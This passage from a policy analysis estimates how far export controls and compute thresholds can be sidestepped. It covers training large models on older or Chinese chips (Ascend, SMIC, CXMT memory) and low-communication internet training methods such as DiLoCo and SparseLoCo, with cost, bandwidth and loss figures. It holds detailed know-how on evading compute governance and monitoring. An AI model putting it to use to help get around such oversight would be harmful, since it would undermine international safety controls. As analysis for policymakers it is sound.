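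At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the smaller run would cost about $0.5 million with H100s and $1.8 million with V100s. Buying the H100s would cost about $56 million, so CSET's warning about ruinous power bills doesn't apply to a V100 run of this size. If the calculation covers whole servers, the V100s use 2.7 times as much electricity as the H100s instead of 3.4 times, because Nvidia rated its server with eight V100s at 3.5 kilowatts and the one with eight H100s at 10.2.

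A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for V3, could need only half as many H100s, which would double both ratios. Nvidia dropped the V100 from the current version of its main programming software in 2025, so V100 owners have to maintain older tools. The V100s would have enough memory, since 17,000 of them at 32 gigabytes each hold about three times as much in total as 2,200 H100s. The developer could also mix them with newer chips, but would lose some efficiency.

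The harder problem is keeping so many chips working together. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. The V100 run at 1e25 FLOP would use about as many chips, so developers already know how to manage a system of that size. A run at 5e26 FLOP would need 52 times as many and, at the same failure rate per chip, would be interrupted every three and a half minutes. Its electricity would also cost about $89 million, instead of $26 million on H100s, and the developer would have to find 857,000 working V100s, a chip from 2017.

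A V100 redesigned for 28 nm is a fairer guide to what the older node would add than the M40, which has no matrix units. TSMC advertised its 16 nm process as twice as dense as 28 nm, with 70 percent less power at the same speed. Together with the estimates for 16 nm and 12 nm, these figures imply that training would take about 2.3 times as many chips as with the V100 and 4.3 times the power. The smaller run would take about 40,000 chips and 22 megawatts, nearly 15 times as much power as with H100s. Its electricity would cost less than $8 million.

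For the larger run, the same calculation gives two million chips and 1.1 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. These are rough figures for a chip that nobody sells, so a country would have to design it, make it in very large numbers and find fast memory for it. At 1e25 FLOP, those steps would be bigger obstacles than the power bill.

### What developers have trained on older chips

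OpenAI used V100s to train GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. The run took about 3.2e23 FLOP, which 10,000 V100s at 30 percent utilization could do in ten days. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, which are 7 nm chips. So 7 nm chips have already produced a model trained with about twice the EU's compute threshold.

China's main AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. In 2025, Huawei's researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. That comes to about 1.1e25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. They also reported 30 percent utilization for a larger mixture-of-experts model trained on about 6,000 Ascends. So the export controls had not stopped a Chinese company from training a model this large without Nvidia's chips.

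Other developers have found Ascends harder to use. According to a 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei's chips, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, although Epoch's analysts expect it to improve as more Chinese developers use it.

The success with Pangu is also weak evidence of what China's factories can produce. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. Huawei got about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company, and Chinese firms stockpiled around 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expects the stockpiles to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on what SMIC and Chinese memory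 makers can produce.

### What China's factories can make in 2026

SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin generation. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that found continued progress in density but a significant lag behind foreign chips in efficiency. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade without EUV machines.

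SMIC doesn't publish its yields, the share of chips that work. Large chips are more likely to contain a defect, which Epoch illustrates with a phone chip of 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of those worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips usable. The usual formula is:

**yield = e^(−defects per unit area × chip area)**

Huawei appears to have designed around this problem. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. In Epoch's example, the yield would rise from about 18 percent to 35 percent. The smaller dies limit each chip's speed. The better version of the 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which first shipped in 2022.

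Sources give conflicting estimates of SMIC's capacity. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China produces fewer than 20,000 wafers at these nodes, apparently per month, and wants to reach 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a much higher estimate for SMIC alone, 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calls it conservative.

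Even the lower figure would cover Huawei's present output. At a 35 percent yield, one wafer gives about 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Making them all to the 950 design would take SMIC around 5,000 wafers a month, before any packaging losses.

But Huawei has to share SMIC's production lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, report that as many as 15 Chinese chip designers are competing for this capacity, and they see capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's factories as a whole were running at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter. The shortage could hold back Huawei's rivals more than Huawei.

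For Huawei, Epoch thinks memory is the tighter limit. It breaks down the 1.5 million Ascends like this:

| Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PRs | Slower memory that China can make itself |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 Ascend 950DTs | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |

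Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, which needs less memory speed. Its memory is less than half as fast as the 950DT's, which makes it a worse choice for training. In total, the 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce. IFP had made a slightly lower estimate in its case against selling H200s to China, expecting China to make 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026.

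Recent news suggests that 240,000 may be too high a figure for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, decided in October to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation of this memory, even though as little as 20 percent of its output is usable (Reuters, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). At SK Hynix, around 70 percent is usable (Popa, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026). In late November, Downing wrote that no Chinese maker yet produced high-bandwidth memory in volume (*China's memory giants have a record year*, 2026). Huawei was shipping chips with high-bandwidth memory under its own brand, but had not said who made the memory.

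### The claim for 14 nm

Some Chinese engineers want to avoid advanced nodes. Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has proposed combining 14 nm processors with 18 nm memory, both made in China. The design would stack the two and join them face to face with dense copper connections, a technique called hybrid bonding, so that data travels a much shorter distance (TrendForce, 2025). Wei says such a chip could come close to Nvidia's 4 nm processors.

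The chip's reported speed doesn't support the claim that it can rival Nvidia's 4nm chips for training. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* puts it at 120 trillion operations a second. If that refers to 16-bit numbers, the chip would be about as fast as a V100 and an eighth as fast as an H100. Wei also spoke of using the technology in a supercomputer that performs 1e21 operations a second, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. At the reported speed, that would take more than eight million chips. The design makes more sense for running models, where memory is often the bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* called the chip hypothetical and found no evidence that it existed.

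Hybrid bonding is a real technique, and China has some advantages in it. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging chips, and US export controls don't cover most of the machines used for hybrid bonding. Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits in its 2026 phone chip, and reports 54 percent more transistors per unit area and 41 percent less power use. But phone chips are smaller and run cooler than AI chips. Huawei doesn't plan to stack the processor circuits in its Ascend AI chips until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to do so in its own chips in 2028, with a much newer manufacturing process.

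### A tax that a state can pay

Chinese chip production is much smaller than Nvidia's, but it is large compared with what a single training run needs. On paper, a run of 1e25 FLOP in 180 days takes about 4,300 Ascend 950DTs, less than 2 percent of the 240,000 that Epoch thinks Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2026. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, they would cost $86 million, about 50 percent more than the H100s. A run of 1e26 FLOP would take 43,000 chips, or 18 percent of the 240,000, and a run of 5e26 FLOP would take about 215,000, or about 90 percent.

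Huawei's software might halve utilization, which would double these numbers, but the first two runs would still be possible. An extra $30 million for a training run is no obstacle for the Chinese state, which already spends far more on its chip industry. The state could also order companies to prioritize one project.

Better methods further reduce the disadvantage of older chips. When methods improve threefold a year, an eightfold hardware disadvantage, as with V100s, delays a given ability by less than two years. At the slower rate of 1.57-fold a year, the delay is about four and a half years.

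### A tax that grows with the frontier

The case for the controls is stronger if keeping up with the leaders is what matters. Nvidia's best chip in 2026 does about seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's, and Epoch expects the gap to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has since moved up one of its next chips, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. That would reduce the lag somewhat, but the new chip still uses SMIC's current process.

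Huawei can't easily make up the difference with more chips. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would reach about one million H100-equivalents a year in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied would raise its output to only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

If the largest training runs grew from 5e26 FLOP by fivefold a year, the rate Sevilla estimated for the frontier, they would reach 1.25e28 FLOP after two years. A run of that size would need 2.7 million H100-equivalents for 180 days. Huawei would need nearly three years at its projected 2028 output to produce that much computing power, even if none of it went to experiments or serving customers.

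Not every leading developer is on that path. Anthropic stayed below 1e26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models, and its lead may depend more on the computing power it uses for research than on the size of its final training runs. If so, the growing hardware gap would slow a Chinese developer's progress, because export controls also restrict computing power for research, but it wouldn't make any one dangerous model impossible to train.

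On present evidence, being limited to older chips is a weak barrier for a state that wants to train one model with 1e25 or even 1e26 FLOP, but a much stronger one for a country that wants to match American companies in research and in the number of people its models can serve.

### The production figures to watch

The most informative figure is the number of working stacks of high-bandwidth memory that Chinese factories deliver. The version of the Ascend 950DT that Epoch expects in 2026 uses four stacks of 24 gigabytes. A 180-day training run of 1e25 FLOP would therefore need about 17,000 working stacks, and a 180-day run of 5e26 FLOP would need about 860,000. If 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's stacks work, it would have to make 2.9 to 4.3 million for the larger run. At SK Hynix's yield, it would have to make 1.2 million.

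Epoch's forecast relies on an estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to this memory by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. If CXMT reaches those volumes and brings its yield close to SK Hynix's well before 2028, Huawei's output could grow much faster than Epoch expects. If yields stay near 20 percent, even a determined government would struggle to supply several large training runs at once.

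Once memory is no longer scarce, SMIC's output will limit the supply of Ascend chips. That output depends on how many 7 nm wafers SMIC allocates to AI chips each month and what share of the 400-square-millimeter dies work. At 5,000 wafers a month and a 35 percent yield, SMIC can supply about 1.5 million Ascends a year.

How much training these chips can support depends on their utilization, the share of peak computing speed they reach in practice, as well as on how many are produced. To test this, a developer other than Huawei would need to complete a run of at least 1e25 FLOP on SMIC-made Ascends with Chinese memory and publish its utilization. The estimates of chips per run would hold at 30 percent, but at 10 percent the 5e26 FLOP run would take about 640,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than two and a half times the number Epoch thinks Chinese memory could support in 2026.

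## How training over ordinary internet connections works and what it loses

A developer who can't buy enough chips, old or new, can try to pool hardware that other people already own. The first obstacle is the slow connections between the machines. Researchers have found several ways to send less data, but most make the model slightly worse for the same amount of computing.

### The 5,000-year calculation

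In ordinary data-parallel training, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, all copies of the model pool their updates after every step. Over the internet, each participant, or peer, would hold one copy.

Epoch AI calculated how long this would take over connections of 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. At 63 million tokens per step, the run has about 235,000 steps. In each one, a peer sends and receives one 32-bit number per parameter:

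**2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8.3 days per step**

**8.3 days × 235,000 steps ≈ 5,300 years**

Epoch AI rounds this to 5,000 years. The figure covers only communication, and the arithmetic would take additional time. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the same connection could handle a model of only about 600 million parameters.

### Exchanging updates less often

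In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each peer trains its copy alone for H steps, and only then do the peers compare how far their copies have moved. Let θ stand for the shared parameters at the start of a round and θ_m for peer m's copy at the end. The peers then update the shared model like this:

**Δ = average of (θ − θ_m) over all peers**

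**v ← βv + Δ**

**θ ← θ − η(Δ + βv)**

Δ is the average change, and v is a running total of earlier changes, each of which counts for a little less every round. β sets how fast their weight shrinks, and η sets the size of the adjustment. This second stage, the "outer optimizer", keeps moving the model in directions that successive rounds have in common.

Peers now exchange one update every H steps, which cuts traffic by a factor of H. With 100 local steps, the 5,300 years become 53. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps with only a small drop in performance. At 500 steps, the total would be about 11 years.

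Peers can also round the numbers they send from 32 bits to 4, which cuts the traffic another eightfold and the transfer time from 53 years to 6.7. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit updates raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09 percent compared with 16-bit ones, while 2-bit updates raised it by 32 percent.

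Evidence conflicts on how many training steps large models can go between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested gaps of up to 300 steps and found that longer gaps did less harm to larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite for gaps of 1,000 steps, which hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model was trained on a different dataset, so size may not explain the whole difference. Until someone tests very long gaps on a much larger model, 30 to 100 steps is a safer assumption than 500.

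DiLoCo by itself suits data centers better than homes. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and found that, for the chips to spend half their time computing, ordinary training needed links of 324 gigabits a second and DiLoCo with 300 local steps needed 1.7 gigabits a second. That is 28 times as fast as the home connection in Epoch AI's example.

### Sending while computing

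In plain DiLoCo, the chips sit idle while the updates travel. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the model into fragments and gives each fragment p its own time slot, t_p. The peers exchange that fragment at every step t for which:

**t mod H = t_p**

Each peer still sends every fragment once every H steps, but it sends different fragments at different times. It keeps training while a fragment is in transit and inserts the averaged version a few steps later.

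Streaming doesn't change the amount of data, so the transfers would still take 6.7 years at the same connection speed. But a peer loses no time to communication if it can send and receive everything while it computes. To fit all the transfers into a 180-day run, it would need a connection of about 810 megabits a second, which some homes and many offices have.

### Sending only the largest changes

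SparseLoCo leaves out most of the update. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, developed it partly at Covenant AI, a company that organizes training over the internet. After H local steps, each peer adds its change Δ to a store, e, of changes it has not yet sent. It then sends the k largest entries and keeps the remainder for later rounds:

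**e ← βe + Δ**

**sent = Q(Top-k(e))**

**e ← e − sent**

Q rounds each number to a few bits, and β is 0.95, so old leftovers fade slowly. The store also replaces DiLoCo's running total. Removing that total from DiLoCo raised the loss of a 512-million-parameter model from 2.76 to 2.87. SparseLoCo has no running total, but with eight peers it reached a loss of 2.70 while sending about 3 percent of the entries. Ordinary training reached 2.69. Each SparseLoCo peer would have sent about 2.8 gigabytes of updates over the whole run, compared with 2,500 gigabytes in ordinary training.

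Two bits per number was enough here but ruined the model in Google's test. The store probably explains much of the difference, because it lets a peer correct its rounding errors in later rounds.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo for a model with 72 billion parameters. Their peers exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block:

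**64 / 4,096 × 14 bits ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter**

That is 146 times less than 32 bits. With the same settings, one update for the 671-billion-parameter model would be 18 gigabytes, and uploading all the updates at 60 megabits a second would take about seven months.

Downloading would take much longer. Each peer picks different entries, so it has to fetch everyone else's update as well as send its own. With 20 peers, the downloads would take 11.5 years at 60 megabits a second, and finishing them in 180 days would require 1.4 gigabits a second. With 10,000 peers, they would take about 6,000 years at 60 megabits a second, longer than in the original calculation.

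There are ways to limit how much each peer downloads. Lidin and colleagues used the updates of at most 20 peers per round. A central server could also add up the updates and send back one merged result. At 4 bits per parameter, downloading the merged results would take about 11 years, however many peers took part. Peers could also exchange updates with only a few others. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested a method in which each peer contacts two others at random. In the harder of two settings with 30 local steps, the method's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.67 for DiLoCo.

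Real transfer times may also differ from these estimates. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, over links limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. By the formula above, the upload alone should have taken more than two minutes. Either the links were faster than stated or the peers transferred some of the data while computing.

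### Splitting the model among machines

All these methods require each peer to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism, which Long relied on in his case for home computers, avoids this by splitting one copy's layers across a chain of machines. Each machine passes its results for each token to the next, and corrections are later sent back along the chain.

The traffic depends on the model's width, which is how many numbers describe each token as it moves between layers. Doubling the width doubles the traffic per token but quadruples the arithmetic, so machines running larger models spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

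DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168. A machine in the middle of the chain sends and receives that many numbers on the way forward and again on the way back. If one chain handled all the training text, using 16-bit numbers, the communication would take:

**4 × 7,168 × 16 bits × 14.8 trillion / 60 million bits per second ≈ 3,600 years**

Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, tested a way to shrink these messages that Pluralis Research had developed. It forces the layers to write their results in a space with only k dimensions instead of d. With X for the results, E for the part that the next machine can work out for itself, and U for a fixed table of d × k numbers, the machines compute:

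**sent = (X − E) × U**

**received = sent × Uᵀ + E**

If k is an eighth of d, the traffic falls by 87.5 percent, and the 3,600 years become about 450. The training time also falls as more chains share the text, to about 4.5 years with 100 chains and about five and a half months with 1,000. The chains still have to average their copies of each layer, using a method like DiLoCo, and this adds traffic.

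Compressing the messages makes the model worse. In a 512-million-parameter model, Obeidi and colleagues measured a loss 3.8 percent higher at 87.5 percent compression and 8.1 percent higher at 99 percent. When half the copies ran on well-connected machines that didn't need compression, the loss was only 3.3 and 7.4 percent higher. The uncompressed copies reduce the error in the average, which helps more when the other copies compress more.

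### How much memory each peer needs

The table applies each method to the 671-billion-parameter model. Its third column gives the connection a peer would need to fit the communication into 180 days.

| Method | Communication at 60 megabits a second | Connection for a 180-day run | Each peer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 5,300 years | 650 gigabits a second | Whole model |
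| DiLoCo, 100 local steps | 53 years | 6.5 gigabits | Whole model |
| The same with 4-bit updates | 6.7 years | 810 megabits | Whole model |
| SparseLoCo, 30 local steps, 20 peers | 7 months up, 11.5 years down | 74 megabits up, 1.4 gigabits down | Whole model |
| 100 chains, 87.5 percent compression | 4.5 years, plus averaging between chains | 550 megabits, plus averaging | A few layers |

For about 20 peers with good fiber connections, bandwidth no longer rules out a model of this size, but memory is a harder requirement to meet. AdamW, the usual training method, keeps two running averages for every parameter, so each peer stores at least three numbers per parameter. At two bytes each, they take up 4 terabytes, the memory of 50 H100s, which would cost about $1.3 million at 2025 prices. A peer can move some of this data into slower memory, but it would still be closer to a small data center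 than to a gaming PC. Fifty H100s is also about three times as many as MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

Pipelines divide a model's layers among machines, so each machine needs less memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so a machine that held one average layer would store 11 billion parameters and need about 66 gigabytes. An H100 has that much memory, but no gaming card does. Layers can be split across several machines, but then more messages have to cross the internet.

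The 5,000-year calculation also ignores machines that drop out, send bad updates or run at different speeds. Epoch AI considers these solvable engineering problems. Google has since tested some of them.

### Not waiting for slow machines

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, every peer has to wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each group of chips, called a "learner", trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central program, the "syncer". The syncer can update a fragment of the model as soon as a minimum number of learners have reported, even if that is only one. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more. It gives each learner's contribution this weight:

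**weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)**

A learner that has read more text since the last exchange therefore counts for more, particularly if it read the text in large batches.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on simulated failures. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, so a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. They compared the method with ordinary training that can drop failed chips and, after a short interruption, continue with the rest. The table shows the share of available computing time spent on useful work.

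| Simulated chips | Time between failures | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 40% | 80% |

Google trained a model with 5 billion parameters on thousands of chips at most, following a simulated schedule of failures. At the failure rate simulated for 1.2 million chips, the model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 69.7 for ordinary training, and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 59.4.

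The assumed failure rate is high for a data center but low for volunteers, who may switch off their computers every night. During the Llama 3.1 run, Meta's H100s were interrupted at a rate of about once per chip every six years. A learner that has been away for a long time also has to copy the current model and its running averages from another learner. For the 671-billion-parameter model, this is a 4-terabyte download, which would take six days at 60 megabits a second.

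The researchers also mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips. Four learners used TPU v5p, and four used another generation, listed in the paper as v5e in one place and v6e in another. The slowest learner was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of random variation.

| Rule for the syncer | Useful computing time | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
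| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Go ahead after the first | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Go ahead after the first, with a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait therefore recovered nearly all the quality without leaving chips idle. But the learners ran at such similar speeds partly because Google had adjusted the number of chips in each. Someone combining H100s with V100s, which are an eighth as fast, could group about eight V100s for every H100 to match speeds. The test doesn't show what happens when learners' speeds differ eightfold.

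Spare hardware can join a training run partway through. In one test with a 2-billion-parameter model, Google started with four learners and at times raised the number to 16. The run took 38 percent less time, compared with 20 percent less for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

In a real-world test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States. Training ran about as fast as in one data center, whereas ordinary training across the same sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Google's researchers call the comparison with ordinary training somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. The sites were also Google's own data centers, which have much better connections than most homes.

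### What more peers cost

Fast communication doesn't help if the peers' work combines badly. Each peer sees different text and moves its copy of the model in a different direction. Google found these movements to be almost at right angles to one another. If M peers each move their copy a distance R, the average therefore moves only about:

**R / √M**

With 16 peers, the shared model moves a quarter as far as each peer's copy did, and with 10,000 peers it would move a hundredth as far. The outer optimizer can take larger steps to compensate, but these also magnify errors.

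Charles and colleagues made the most systematic measurements. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight peers, using 30 local steps. They used the results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained on up to four peers.

With eight peers, the smallest model's loss was 3.9 percent higher than with ordinary training, but the gap was only 1.1 percent at 2.4 billion parameters. With four peers, the 10-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.3 percent higher. With two, it was slightly lower than with ordinary training, because the outer optimizer improves results even when there is only one peer.

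Small differences in loss can stand for a lot of computing. In these experiments, the loss of ordinary training fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Each model also got 20 tokens per parameter, so training compute grew with N². Together these give a rough conversion:

**extra compute ≈ (loss with peers / loss with ordinary training)^21**

By this formula, matching ordinary training takes about 23 percent more compute for each 1 percent of extra loss. The next table applies it to other experiments too. The last column divides the number of peers by the extra compute, which shows how many peers' worth of useful work the group did. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, tested the largest numbers of peers, up to 128. They also developed IsoLoCo, which evens out the average update so that a few strong directions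 don't dominate it.

| Experiment | Parameters | Peers | Extra loss | Compute needed, relative to ordinary training | Useful work, in peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo | 35 million | 8 | 3.9% | 2.2 times | 3.6 |
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo | 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% | 1.3 times | 6.4 |
| Sarfi and colleagues, DiLoCo | 512 million | 32 | 8.9% | 6 times | 5 |
| Sarfi and colleagues, SparseLoCo | 512 million | 32 | 7.1% | 4 times | 8 |
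| Sarfi and colleagues, SparseLoCo | 2 billion | 16 | 0.9% | 1.2 times | 13 |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo | 178 million | 128 | 16.5% | 25 times | 5 |
| Horoi and colleagues, IsoLoCo | 178 million | 128 | 9.7% | 7 times | 18 |

The conversion is least reliable for the other teams' models, which learned from different data, and for the largest gaps. Even so, the results show clearly enough that training a small model across a large group wastes most of the group's work, while training a model with a few billion parameters wastes much less, at least with up to 16 peers. Better ways of combining updates also help a lot, although what works in one system may not work in another. When Google tried the merging technique behind IsoLoCo in a setup where learners exchanged part of the model at every step, simpler averaging gave better results.

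### How far the sixfold estimate reaches

Epoch AI concluded from the work of Charles and colleagues that going from one peer to eight costs as much as losing a third of the compute, so a developer needs about 1.5 times as much. It added that, "naively", 10,000 peers would need six times as much. The second figure follows if every eightfold increase in peers multiplies the cost by 1.5:

**extra compute ≈ 1.5^(log M / log 8)**

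For 10,000 peers, the exponent is about 4.4, which gives a factor of 1.5^4.4, or about 6. If methods improve threefold a year, that factor would put a network about 20 months behind a data center using the same chips.

No experiment supports the estimate at that scale. Ten thousand peers is 1,250 times the most that Charles and colleagues tested, which was eight, and they tested eight only on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Their formula for loss as a function of both model size and number of peers gives slightly different answers, about 1.6 times for eight peers and 9 times for 10,000. Of the three other formulas they tried, the one that best predicted held-out results has the number of peers in the exponent, so it can't sensibly describe thousands of them. They left the right formula as an open question.

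The experiments with 32 and 128 peers suggest that a sixfold penalty is too low an estimate for small models. DiLoCo reached that penalty with 32 peers at 512 million parameters and far exceeded it with 128 peers at 178 million parameters. But part of that loss arises because researchers usually fix the total amount of text per step and divide it among the peers. Horoi and colleagues used about 524,000 tokens per step for their 178-million-parameter model, so each of 128 peers had only 4,096 tokens, or two passages of text.

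*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) supports this explanation with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, dividing a fixed amount of text per step among more peers makes the updates noisier, but adding peers always helps if each one brings its own text. A real network could therefore do better than these tests by processing more text per step, but only up to a point. By Charles and colleagues' formula, the best amount of text per step grows with the number of peers to the power 0.34. It would be about 23 times as large for 10,000 peers as for one, so each of the 10,000 would process less than 1/400 as much text per step as a single peer training alone.

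The penalty also depends on the number of copies of the model, which can be far smaller than the number of machines. If 10,000 machines formed chains of 61, each holding one copy, there would be only 164 copies, and Epoch AI's rule would put the penalty at 2.7 times instead of six. But Obeidi and colleagues found that compressing the messages within each chain degraded training by 3.8 percent, which converts to about 2.2 times the compute and brings the total back to roughly six. Their model was small, and larger ones may lose less.

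A reasonable estimate is that training a model with billions of parameters across up to about 20 well-equipped peers takes 20 to 50 percent more compute. For thousands of copies of the model, a sixfold increase is a placeholder that could be several times too high or too low.

### Testing thousands of peers

A training run over the internet with thousands of participants wouldn't show how much this method loses, because nobody would train the same model again in a data center for comparison. A simulation on one cluster would be better. The loss depends on what the participants exchange and when, so the cluster can imitate thousands of them by doing each one's share of the work in turn.

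Researchers could train the same model with 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 simulated peers and compare each result with the best ordinary run. Epoch AI's rule predicts that these groups would need 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.1 times as much compute as the ordinary run. Charles and colleagues' formula predicts about seven times as much for the largest group. Researchers would need to run each test twice, once with a fixed total amount of text per step and once with every peer adding its own text.

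Training a 2.4-billion-parameter model on 48 billion tokens would take one H100 about 20 days. Storage is a larger problem than computation, because 4,096 copies of the model with their running averages would fill about 59 terabytes. The training text would also be too short for a fair test, because if each of 4,096 peers read 4,096 tokens per step, the run would end after fewer than 100 exchanges.

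A 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens would allow about 400 exchanges. Each run would take about 350 H100-days and 250 terabytes of storage, which a government institute could afford. The researchers should repeat the test with SparseLoCo and with compressed pipelines, since a network of thousands of peers would probably need both. They should also test several model sizes, because the main uncertainty is whether the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow with thousands of copies instead of eight.

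## What has been trained over the internet so far

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI finished in March 2026, is the strongest well-documented model trained from scratch over the public internet. It performs about as well as a model Meta released in 2023. Its training took roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025.

The figures in the table come from the developers, except that FLOP is six times parameters times tokens. A dash marks a missing figure.

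| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware per peer | Peers | Comparable data center model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | 8 H100s | Up to 14 | Slightly below LLaMA-2-7B |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | – | – | Well below LLaMA-2-7B |
| Pluralis's 7.5B model | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | – | One consumer GPU | Over 1,700 | – |
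| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | At least 8 B200s | 17 on average | LLaMA-2-70B |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6e20 | One A100 | 48 | None; stopped after two days |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6e22 | Mostly one consumer GPU | 330, plus Pluralis's own | A reference run of the same model |

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with peers it had approved in advance. The peers alternated between computing for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for about eight. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the model scored 32.7 percent. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model trained with 40 percent more compute, scored 41.7 percent. Epoch AI rated INTELLECT-1 about equal to a small Alibaba model trained with similar compute at around the same time, so training over the internet may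 have reduced its performance only slightly.

Nous Research, another startup, used nearly five times as much compute for Consilience 40B and got a worse model. When Lidin and colleagues tested a version from its first run, it scored below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests. It scored 24.2 on MMLU, where guessing would give 25. The training data included computer code and text in many languages, which these tests don't cover, and Lidin and colleagues said the project was still under way. Even so, the FLOP column is a poor guide to how capable these models are.

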